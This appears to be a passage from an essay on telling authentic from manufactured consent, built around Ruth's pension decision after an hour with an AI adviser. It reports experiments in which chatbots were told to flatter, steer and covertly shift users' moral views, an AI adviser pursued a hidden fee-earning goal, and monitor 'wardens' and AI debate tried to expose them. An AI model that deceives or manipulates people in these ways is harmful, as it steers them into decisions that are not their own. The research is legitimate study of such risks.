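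Rosati also doubted that a fully informed self has any authority over the actual one. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, summarises Rosati's argument that the theory identifies people with their current motives, although they may have ideals of becoming somebody different. For example, Ruth might be fearful but determined not to base her decisions on fear. Beaulieu responds by treating such ideals as part of a person's motives. That seems sensible, and it would give *S*+ a reason to discount the dread even if it is one of Ruth's strongest feelings.

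Even if one person can take in all the facts, the order in which they learn them may affect their judgment. Ruth, for example, might spend a year studying fund charges and then a year visiting retired people who lost savings through other people's mistakes. She might finish the first year so confident in professional managers that the losses seem like rare accidents to her. If she made the visits first, she might distrust everything she later read about managers. She would end up with the same facts either way, but she would approve of the arrangement only in the first case.

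We can't ask which of them judged correctly, because under the definition there is no correct answer apart from what *S*+ would say. Asking Ruth which way of reflecting she trusts may not help, since her answer may depend on how she feels after the hour with the adviser. To ask her idealised self instead, we would already have to have chosen an idealisation. The evidential reading works better here. If Ruth would approve after every reasonable way of thinking it through, that is good evidence that the arrangement fits her values. If her answer depends on which year came first, her values may not determine an answer, and the adviser may have made the decision for her.

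### When the adviser has changed where reflection starts

In all these versions, reflection starts from the person's existing desires and dispositions. The genetic counsellor and the friend with the car did not shape those, but Ruth's adviser may have. It could have turned an occasional worry about her daughter into the thing she cares about most.

Railton's conditions correct errors about facts and about means. If the adviser has changed Ruth's ends, *S*+ may inherit the changed ends and reason flawlessly towards signing. According to a blog post on Railton, he told its writer that full information could also change A's ultimate desires. But nothing guarantees that it would undo this change. Rawls's conditions have the same weakness if the adviser has turned her fear into one of her fundamental desires.

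Brandt's do somewhat better, since a fear that rests only on the adviser's repetition might fade as Ruth repeatedly considered the facts. But if her daughter is short of time and money, the facts support some fear of being a burden. In that case, the adviser distorted how much the fear weighs against everything else Ruth wants, and more facts won't necessarily restore the old balance.

A better approach is to begin the reflection with Ruth as she was before the conversation, keeping the attitudes she had then, and use *R* to add an accurate understanding of the charges, the risks, her daughter's situation and the firm's interest in her signature. The but-for test also removed the adviser's influence, but it removed good arguments along with the pressure. If this informed Ruth would not sign, and would not want the actual Ruth to sign either, something other than information probably made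 the difference.

This version would still wrongly fail some authentic consent, because people's values can change for good reasons that are hard to describe as new information, as they might after an evening with a dying friend. It would also pass Ruth's consent if Ruth had always longed to delegate, no matter how the adviser got her signature. Applying it also requires evidence of what Ruth was like beforehand, such as old letters to her bank or how she dealt with earlier offers.

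That evidence is easiest to use when the influence lasted an hour. If Ruth had talked to the adviser every day for three years, the tester would have to consider Ruth as she was at 59, when her income, health and hopes for retirement may have been different. Restoring that earlier Ruth would erase the changes that were her own along with those the adviser caused.

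## What people do when they are asked to reconsider

We can't ask Ruth's idealised self anything, but we can show Ruth what she signed and ask her to reconsider. Economists have run similar experiments with choices between gambles, where they can tell exactly when a person's answers conflict.

### Confronting people with their own contradictions

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, began by asking 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One of the six rules was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants had a reason to take the question seriously, because the researchers might use a rule they endorsed to make a choice for them with real money at stake. On average, about 85% endorsed each rule. Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked to tempt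 them into breaking the rules, and those who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule and their choices on one screen. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or change neither. In 47% of the 468 conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they gave up the rule, and in 37% they did neither. Tiredness may explain some of the inaction. In another version of the experiment, which produced more conflicts to review, people left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last.

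People might revise a choice just because a researcher has pointed out a problem with it. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as preferring C to A. Only about one participant in ten endorsed these opposite rules. When those participants' choices broke one, they changed the choices in 20% of cases and gave up the rule in 35%, so they weren't simply obeying whatever rule they were shown.

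The results were weaker in an online experiment with 500 people and a harder rule: a preference between two gambles shouldn't change when both are mixed with the same third gamble. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 31% of conflicts, but they changed them to fit the opposite rule just as often. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the rule, while high scorers did each about equally often. Some people may therefore have changed their choices out of deference to a rule they didn't fully understand.

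In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People clearly favoured the rule over its opposite for only two of the six rules. One was the rule about A, B and C. The other implies that a diner who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie should still pick soup when the pie runs out. Bayle and colleagues then tested the menu rule on 451 new participants. Those who had endorsed the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for its opposite. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people often can't recognise a violation of a complicated rule even when someone shows it to them. For some rules, there was also too little data to tell whether people favoured the rule over its opposite. For example, participants broke the opposite of the simplest rule only seven times.

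Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, studied choices more like Ruth's. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary investments that would determine how much they could spend each year after 65. They presented the same investments in several frames, for example as a series of chance events or as the overall odds of each final income. When a student's answers differed between frames, the researchers showed the student both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ.

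Among the 237 students who returned for another session two to four weeks later, 46.0% of these confrontations led to a consistent pair of answers. When the researchers asked the same question about pairs that already matched, students changed only 1.9% of them. This comparison shows students weren't changing answers at random, but they may still have wanted to look consistent, since that would also lead them to leave matching pairs alone.

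Inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of the possible number at the start to 8.4% by the end of the second session, although some inconsistency had returned between sessions. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, 72.5% of initial answers and 77.7% of final answers matched across the two sessions. We might have expected a bigger rise if reflection had been uncovering a settled preference in each student.

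Students said they made 45.7% of their revisions because they had made a mistake, and 38.4% because answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer as a sign that students had come to understand their preferences better. But answering the questions may also have given students new preferences, which would be an actual case of the problem behind the conditional fallacy.

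### Explaining answers they never gave

The participants in these experiments saw an accurate record of their choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden have studied what people do when the record is false. In 2005 they asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Many people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing that face. The researchers call this choice blindness.

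People can also be led to defend political opinions they didn't express. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed voters during a Swedish general election on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They used sleight of hand to replace some answers with ones from the opposite camp, then invited the voters to explain their views. Voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers and argued for positions they hadn't taken. Some then changed how they intended to vote. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* reports similar reversals in a survey of moral views.

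People can also adopt an answer they never gave. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered people's answers about an event they had witnessed and questioned them again later. When people had missed the change, 68% of their answers moved towards the false version, while 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. The study tested memories, and values might behave differently. But *Depolarizing American voters* describes a similar effect on attitudes, in which false feedback about their survey answers made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment. The researchers think people infer their reasons from the answers they seem to have given, much as an onlooker would.

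Choice blindness has limits. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions when the method was used in Argentina. Participants were also less confident in altered answers than in their own, even when they hadn't noticed the switch, and some answers were much harder to alter than others. Low confidence may therefore be a sign that an answer isn't the person's own. That sign would be unreliable in Ruth's case, because a persuasive conversation can also raise confidence, as it did in the experiment by Smith and colleagues.

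Ruth really did sign, unlike the Swedish voters, but their experience is still a reason not to put much weight on how well she explains her decision. If someone asks why she delegated, she might say that markets move quickly and she doesn't want to burden her daughter. She could sincerely give those reasons whether they had moved her for years or the adviser had supplied them that evening, so endorsing her decision after reflection, even with good reasons, doesn't show where it came from. A tester would probably learn more by giving her a blank form and asking her to choose again.

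### Prompts during the conversation

People can also reflect while someone is still trying to influence them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them at ten points. It flattered them, favoured particular brands, claimed to have human memories, introduced topics they hadn't raised and encouraged careless behaviour.

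The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing about the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. For the other two groups, a separate AI system monitored the conversation. When it detected a tactic, a cartoon dog barked and a question prompted the participant to think about what the chatbot had just written. One of these groups could dismiss the question, and the other had to write a reply before continuing.

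| Help given | How often people followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Question they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Question they had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the question that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference compared with no help. The groups were too small to conclude that briefings are useless or that having to write a reply made the question less effective. The clearest result came from a choice between two hotels, where the chatbot promoted the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw questions they could dismiss.

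None of the groups became measurably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and afterwards all five groups gave similar ratings of how much manipulation there had been. Flattery was especially hard to spot. When the chatbot flattered people, they followed it 77% of the time and flagged only 4% of the flattering messages. Asking Ruth whether she felt manipulated would therefore be a poor test, although a well-timed question during the hour might have changed what she did.

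Following the chatbot less often isn't always an improvement, since some of its suggestions may have suited the person. The dog also barked at about four messages per participant in which the researchers hadn't planned any manipulation, so its questions may have made people warier in general. The hotel result is more persuasive because the chatbot's choice was worse on both price and ratings.

### Whether manufactured agreement fades

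A cooling-off period would separate authentic from manufactured agreement if only the authentic kind lasted. Laws on assisted dying rely on a similar idea when they require patients to repeat a request.

The effects of AI persuasion fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained a month later. In the newer experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect was gone after about ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect.

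Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as human persuaders did, 14% against 5%. They point out that its effect might have been expected to fade sooner, because its long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to argue back. Earlier research suggests that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny are less likely to last. If shallow persuasion did fade faster, that could help identify manufactured consent.

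Some covert influence shows no sign of fading over shorter periods. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then secretly tried to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones. Among the 47 people who returned, the ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 out of 9 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation. The experiment was small, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, although Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out.

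More welcome kinds of influence can last just as well. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people in which a conversation with an AI raised their intellectual humility, roughly their willingness to accept that they might be wrong. The gain was the same size 14 days later.

Agreement may last even if it was manufactured and fade even if it was authentic, because people forget good arguments too. To find out whether waiting helps tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare how quickly the effects of manipulation and sound argument wear off on the same question, and none of these experiments did that. They also measured average changes in opinion, which can shrink by half because everyone moves halfway back to their original view or because half the people return to it completely.

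Waiting should still help with tiredness and hurry. A week later, Ruth would no longer be fifty minutes into a conversation, and she could have phoned her daughter. But if the authorisation stays in force unless she cancels it, her silence will be weak evidence that she agrees, since people tend to stick with defaults. The week tests her agreement only if she has to sign again to keep the authorisation in force.

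### What Ruth's second look could find

Ruth has always said that she never puts money where she can't keep an eye on it. Suppose a tester who doesn't work for the firm visits her after that week and shows her this rule beside the authorisation. Reconsidering is best at catching this kind of defect, because the conflict is simple and the rule is older than the conversation. If she cancels because of the rule, she probably made a mistake by her own standards when she signed. If she gives up the rule instead, the tester needs to ask whether she had doubted it before that evening. If she leaves both in place, as participants did in over a third of Nielsen and Rehbeck's conflicts, the tester has learned very little.

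The visit could also catch false beliefs if the tester supplies the facts. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for a conspiracy theory. Researchers then told participants that it had misled them, and another copy of the AI rebutted each false claim. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending lower than before the AI argued for it. Reconsidering without the rebuttals might have reduced belief much less, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

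Ruth's adviser told her nothing false, so the tester would have nothing to rebut. If the adviser mainly increased her dread of being a burden, that dread might not conflict with any rule she holds, and it might not fade within a week. She could explain it well and sign again.

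## Agreement after hearing a rival adviser

When Ruth reconsiders on her own, she relies mostly on what the adviser told her. If it never mentioned that another firm sells nearly the same funds for half the charge, she won't learn that from a week of careful thought, but a rival adviser might tell her. The rival-adviser test counts Ruth's agreement as authentic if she would still agree after a second adviser argued for leaving the money alone or warned her about the first.

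The reasoning behind the test goes like this:

1. A persuader whom nobody contradicts succeeds by selecting what the person hears.
2. A rival with the opposite aim supplies what the persuader left out.
3. A person who has heard both sides decides on the merits.
4. So agreement that outlasts the rival rests on the merits.

"Merits" here must mean the merits as the person sees them, because the woman who lends money to her hopeless brother can authentically agree to what a financial expert would call a mistake. The conclusion then follows from the three premises, but each premise is a claim about how people respond to persuasion, and researchers have tested all three to some extent.

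### What a lone persuader can do

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether specific claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, a single AI adviser (GPT-4o) then argued for a randomly assigned answer. It cited sources, and people could question it over three rounds. Average accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but many people changed their answers. When the adviser was right and the person had started out wrong, 75% of people switched to the right answer. When the adviser was wrong and the person had started out right, 51% gave up the right answer.

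So advisers had an advantage when they argued for the truth, but it wasn't large enough to protect people from wrong advisers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found even less advantage for the truth. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. When nobody told participants the correct answers afterwards, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Arguing for the truth helped only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Rahman and colleagues may have found a larger advantage because their advisers could cite sources, which presumably gave the true side better material.

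Feedback changed this. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Ruth will get no such feedback for years, and even then she won't know how her money would have done elsewhere.

Persuaders succeed only partly by leaving things out. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, conversations with the assistant moved people much more than a bare statement of its answer did, and the strategy most closely linked to success was flattery. A rival can't counter flattery by supplying a missing fact, and no fact was missing when Ruth's adviser brought up her daughter for the fourth time.

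### How much the rival has to add

A rival adviser can also leave out some of what the first adviser omitted. Suppose ten considerations of equal weight bear on Ruth's decision, four for delegating and six against, and her adviser mentions only the four. A rival who mentions all six shows her that the case against delegating is stronger, but if the rival mentions only three, she has heard four considerations for delegating and three against. She therefore agrees again, and the test wrongly passes her consent as authentic.

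The rival in this example may be honest but slow. If an AI makes claims as quickly as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, few human advisers could answer them all.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review earlier experiments in which two advisers argued over reading-comprehension questions. At first, short debates did not help people answer correctly, but debate did better than a single adviser once the debaters could draw on a text the person judging them couldn't see. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives people information they lack, and less when it has to change what they already believe.

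### Competing frames in politics

Political scientists studied rival persuaders long before chatbots. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), James Druckman gave people problems like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. People who saw one frame showed the usual framing effect. The effect shrank or disappeared among those who also saw the opposite frame or who discussed the problem with people who had seen a different one.

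The opposite frame in such problems adds no facts, so Druckman's result suggests that a rival can help just by describing the same choice differently. But political opponents usually raise different considerations. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and Druckman studied opinions on managing urban growth and on whether to allow an extremist group to hold a rally. Opponents of the rally could stress public safety, while its supporters stressed free speech. The researchers had established beforehand which arguments people found strong and which weak.

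Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, so average opinion was close to that of people who had heard neither. When people heard a strong argument and a weak opposing one, the strong one still moved opinion. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition alters the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it.

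In this research, a "strong" argument is one that people find persuasive, whether or not it is a good one. Ruth's agreement could therefore survive hearing a rival adviser only because the first adviser's case was more appealing. Even when two frames cancel out on average, some individuals may have moved one way and some the other. The average opinion of people who have heard nothing is also an odd standard for consent, because they may know very little about the choice.

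### Two AI advisers and a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

Rahman and colleagues compared their single adviser with debates of this kind. In another 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim, and the person could question both. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, ten points above the final accuracy with a single adviser. People with mainstream views gained most from a second adviser, ending at 71.1% accuracy after a debate, compared with 55.9% after a single adviser. They changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Sceptics also did 4.7 points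 better after debates, but that difference could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know well. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single AI adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

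The experiment collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, but only about 90 came from the group whose accuracy rose by 16 points. That group also started ten points behind the group with a single adviser, so part of its gain may be a rebound from an unlucky start. Two more groups read the debates and answered alone before discussing them with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, and either rise could be due to chance. Across the three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect.

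The premise that people who have heard both sides decide on the merits is therefore true only as a tendency. After a debate, about 30% of judgments were wrong in Rahman and colleagues' study and about 40% in Carro and colleagues'. People's confidence helps somewhat in telling which judgments to trust. Among people in Carro and colleagues' experiment who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate, 74% were right. After hearing a single adviser, people became more confident without becoming more accurate. If Ruth is sure of her decision after hearing a rival adviser, her confidence is better evidence that she is right than it was at the end of the hour.

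### A rival who only warns

A rival adviser can also just warn the person about the first adviser, without arguing the opposite case. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people, who each made four decisions after talking to an AI. They chose which candidate to hire, which of two plans to pitch to a board, which of three funds to invest in and how much of their computer a coding assistant could access. In two of the conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund that earned it the highest fee. In the other two, it gave honest help.

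Half of the participants also had a "warden", a second, less capable AI model that read the conversation as it happened. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden either sent nothing or sent the participant a note describing what looked manipulative and suggesting what to do about it. The warden couldn't block anything, and the adviser never saw the notes.

People did what the hidden-goal adviser wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. But when the adviser was honest, the warden made people less likely to make the right decision, by an average of 8.6 points.

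| Decision | Fall in the hidden-goal adviser's success | Effect of the warden when the adviser was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 45 points | Made some people too wary of the worst outcome |
| File access | 39 points | People often offered narrower access instead |
| Board pitch | 38 points | Moved people towards the better plan |
| Hiring | 19 points (could be chance) | Mistook talk of trade-offs for steering |

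The 8.6-point fall is less certain than the 35-point fall, because the researchers had planned the main comparison in advance and treated the effect on honest advice as exploratory. They also had no group who decided without an adviser. Some of the 30.4% who chose the hidden-goal adviser's option despite the warden may have preferred it anyway, so we can't count them all as people the warden failed to protect.

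We also don't know why the warden worked. People may have responded to its reasons, to the alert itself or to having company. Wachowiak and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in simulations where AI models played the people being advised. The hidden-goal adviser's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concerns than when it could only announce a risk. This fits earlier evidence that interfaces which label and explain each tactic do more than a sponsorship notice, but nobody has yet repeated the comparison with people.

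### Whether the contest is fair

Every version of the test depends on how persuasive the rival is. If the first adviser is much more persuasive, people may keep agreeing with it because of its skill. If the rival is more persuasive, they may drop a decision that was their own. A human rival would probably be outmatched, as even the elite debaters were.

The warden's results are somewhat reassuring because it was weaker than the model it was watching. In the simulations, the hidden-goal adviser succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the model being advised, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. The simulated people followed the warden's advice far more closely than real people did, so these figures probably overstate how well a weak warden would work. Pointing out a trick plausibly takes less skill than performing one, but this may not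 hold for winning an argument about a subject like pension funds.

Matching the two advisers is difficult. Debate experiments usually use two copies of the same model, but earlier work that Carro and colleagues cite found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. If a model leans towards professional management, the copy arguing for delegation would have an advantage.

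The order of speaking can also affect the result. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in each round, because earlier research had found that judges may favour whoever speaks second. They also reversed the order of the arguments in half of the debates. A tester can't do that with Ruth, who has already heard the adviser for an hour and would hear the rival last. But the tester could ask both advisers for written statements of the same length, each prepared without seeing the other's, and then for one reply from each. If comparable customers kept siding with whoever replied last, the tester would have found another framing effect, this one caused by the order of the replies.

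Two copies of one model may overlook the same things. If neither mentions that Ruth could leave her savings in a cheap fund that tracks the market, she could hear a lively argument and still miss her best option. Carro and colleagues found a hint of this problem among AI judges. When seven copies of the same model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, while the accuracy of seven judges built from different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the models may not explain the whole difference. The study tested judges rather than advisers, but advisers probably have the same problem.

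Common ownership of the two advisers is worse, because a firm that supplies both has a reason to make the rival lose. Its rival could raise three feeble objections, let the main adviser answer them and leave Ruth feeling that she has heard both sides. Nobody has tested this. The adviser and the warden in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment both came from Google, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate ownership matters, and the researchers, unlike such a firm, wanted the warden to succeed. As with the list of frames, somebody with no stake in Ruth's answer should choose the rival. Hospitals follow a similar principle when they give a living organ donor an advocate who doesn't work for the recipient's medical team.

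### When the rival produces the refusal

A rival adviser can select facts and play on fears as well as any salesman. A detailed enough story about one pensioner's ruin could make Ruth cancel an arrangement she had wanted for years, even if the first adviser had done nothing wrong.

The honest advisers lost 8.6 points, so this can happen even when the rival is meant to help. Wachowiak and colleagues had told the warden to stay silent about routine requests and to avoid speculation, but it still described an honest adviser's emphasis on the best average return as possible manipulation. This encouraged people already inclined to worry about losses.

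One reply is that a manufactured refusal does less harm than manufactured consent, since it gives nobody any rights over Ruth's money and she can change her mind tomorrow. That is a reason to prefer a cautious rival when an agreement would be hard to undo, but it doesn't make the test more accurate. Refusing could also harm Ruth, if she goes on dreading her bank statements for another ten years because someone frightened her.

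A better answer is to let the first adviser respond, and to judge her refusal by the same standards as her agreement. That means considering whether she would still refuse if someone explained the rival's conduct to her, or if the rival had given the same figures without the story. The replies have to stop at some point, because each one is another influence. But one round would probably counter the crudest scares, and the debate experiments suggest that people can cope with that much argument.

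### Questions with no correct answer

Rahman and colleagues could score people's judgments because scientists had checked the claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues scored judgments of statements they had written to be true or false, and Wachowiak and colleagues decided in advance which candidate was stronger and which fund was best. Consent often has no correct answer to score against, and a debate that makes people more accurate about aircraft policy may not make their decisions any more their own.

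In the investment decision, the researchers told participants that their goal was to get the highest return, so a warden that made them worry about the worst outcome was pushing them toward a worse choice. But Ruth's savings have to last the rest of her life, and she may sensibly care more about avoiding a large loss than about the average return. A warning that counted as a false alarm in the experiment could be very useful to her.

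This is a serious limit on the evidence, but the test is still useful on questions of value, because most of them also involve questions of fact. What the funds charge, how often managed funds beat the market and whether Ruth can cancel at any time all have answers. A rival can correct her mistakes about these and leave her to decide how much peace of mind is worth. For that decision, we have to check whether her choice fits what she cared about beforehand, such as her rule about keeping an eye on her money. If the rival reminds her of the rule and she still delegates, there is no correct answer to check her decision against.

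### Detecting a bad agreement and replacing it

Hearing a rival can reveal that Ruth's agreement was defective, or it can put her in a position to make a better one. If she hears the rival a week after signing and then signs again, her new agreement may well be authentic, but that doesn't show that the old one was. Perhaps the adviser had manufactured her first signature, and she only then thought the matter through properly and happened to reach the same conclusion. The adviser would have her authentic consent from the second signature onwards, but that wouldn't excuse the transfers it had made during the week.

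If Ruth cancels instead, she may have seen through the adviser's pressure, heard from the rival about a new fund that nobody could have mentioned a week earlier, or been scared by the rival. Only the first is evidence of manufactured consent. A tester could distinguish these reasons in a group of customers by giving some only the missing facts, others only an account of the adviser's conduct, and the rest both. For Ruth alone, the best clue is probably whether the adviser knew the decisive fact and withheld it.

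The experiments mostly show what a rival adviser can prevent. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, the warden was there from the start, so nobody agreed before hearing the warning. In the debate experiments, people gave their first answer before anyone had tried to persuade them, then heard both sides together. None of these experiments followed the order of events in Ruth's case, where one adviser wins somebody over and a rival comes in afterwards. The closest result comes from the correction that followed the AI's arguments for a conspiracy theory, but those arguments contained lies that the correction could expose.

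### A rival for Ruth

The evidence for giving Ruth a rival adviser before she signs is much stronger than the evidence for using one to check her agreement afterwards. The investment decision in the warden experiment was the one most like hers, and it was where the warden reduced the adviser's success the most. A rival present during the hour could have told her in the fiftieth minute that she was tired, that she would lose nothing by waiting, and that the adviser had mentioned her daughter every time she hesitated.

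Since Ruth has already signed, the next best test is for an independent body to choose a rival adviser built on a different model, give it the transcript and have it tell her what the original adviser left out. Each adviser would then submit its written statement and one reply, and Ruth would start again with a blank form. If she signs it, we have fairly good reason to think her agreement doesn't depend on facts the original adviser withheld. If she leaves it blank, the tester still has to find out why.

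A rival adviser is least equipped to deal with Ruth's dread of being a burden. It can point out how often the first adviser used that fear, but it doesn't know whether the fear is justified. Her daughter does, and the rival could at least suggest that Ruth call her before signing.

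## Agreement that people would endorse later

The later-endorsement test counts an agreement as authentic if the person approves of it when looking back. Unlike the earlier tests, it uses what Ruth learns from living with the arrangement. After two years, she will know whether she enjoys not thinking about money or lies awake wondering where it is. If she then says she is glad she signed, that seems better evidence than anything she could have said a week after the conversation.

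A tester who can wait can ask Ruth later whether she approves, but one who has to decide today can only predict her answer. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* has a vaguer version of this test, on which an influence should make people better off "as judged by themselves". That phrase doesn't specify when they judge. Ruth could judge the arrangement before the conversation, a week after it or in ten years' time, and give a different answer each time.

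### From piano lessons to psychiatric wards

Parents who make a child take piano lessons often say that the child will be glad later. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin) defended this reasoning, and Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) quotes him as calling it "future-oriented consent". Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions as a wager that their children will eventually see them as wise. Donald VanDeVeer's *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986) relied instead on what the person would have agreed to at the time if they had known the relevant facts and been thinking normally. This is closer to a reflection test because it doesn't depend on how the person feels afterwards.

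Howard prefers the word "endorsement" because philosophers disagree about whether anyone can consent to something that has already happened. Endorsing a decision also differs from liking its result. In one of Howard's examples, a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy about the money and still think the gamble was wrong. Ruth might likewise be pleased in two years only because markets rose, so a tester should ask whether she stands by the decision itself.

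In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called the "thank you theory" of compulsory hospital treatment, according to which patients who recover may be grateful to the doctors who overruled them. But his test didn't depend on a patient's thanks. In a passage quoted in Jonas Robitscher's review of Stone's book, Stone asks whether "a reasonable man" with the patient's illness would give up some freedom in that institution for treatment with a known range of results. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, an incompetent refusal and a decent institution. Like the prudent-patient standard in *Canterbury*, his test could approve treatment that the particular patient would never be grateful for.

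### What patients say afterwards

William Gardner and his colleagues investigated whether patients change their minds. For *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), they interviewed 433 people within two days of admission to two American psychiatric hospitals. About a third were there involuntarily. The researchers managed to interview 62% of the patients again a few weeks after discharge.

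Of 64 patients who said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 later said that they had needed it. Only nine of the 198 who had thought they needed it changed their minds. If patients' answers were merely unstable, we would expect roughly equal numbers to move each way.

This partly supports Stone, but the patients showed little sign of gratitude. They rated how much others had coerced them, and how fairly, about the same as before, which also suggests that they weren't just in a better mood. Among those who had first denied needing hospital, 44% of the patients who had felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who thought that later approval doesn't cancel an earlier refusal. At most, it suggests that doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight.

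A much larger European project found a similar level of approval. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analysed its data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten countries. Three months after admission, researchers interviewed 1,353 of them, and 62.6% thought the admission had been right. Approval was 57.7% among patients whom staff had medicated by force and 64.6% among the rest. The overall figure would be 42% if none of the patients missing from the interviews approved, and 75% if all of them did. About half of the eligible patients never joined the study.

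Whether patients endorse their admission later also depends on what they are asked. According to *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023), two thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. In a small Japanese web survey, *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services* (2018), 68% of the people whom a regional governor had ordered into hospital (19 people) thought it had been necessary. *Coercion in psychiatric care* (2010) cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later considered their admission justified or their treatment beneficial. It also cites a study in which 51% of committed patients said their care had violated them as a person.

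Patients can evidently think an admission was necessary and still object to how it happened, just as Ruth could stand by her decision and resent how the adviser got her to make it.

### Approval that the act itself produces

Psychiatric treatment changes how patients think, so their later approval may mean that their judgment has recovered or that the treatment has altered it. In an extreme case from Rawls, which Howard discusses, a psychiatrist plans to give a patient shock therapy that will replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another. Afterwards she will sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement irrelevant. If it counted, the psychiatrist could justify the treatment by an approval that only the treatment had produced.

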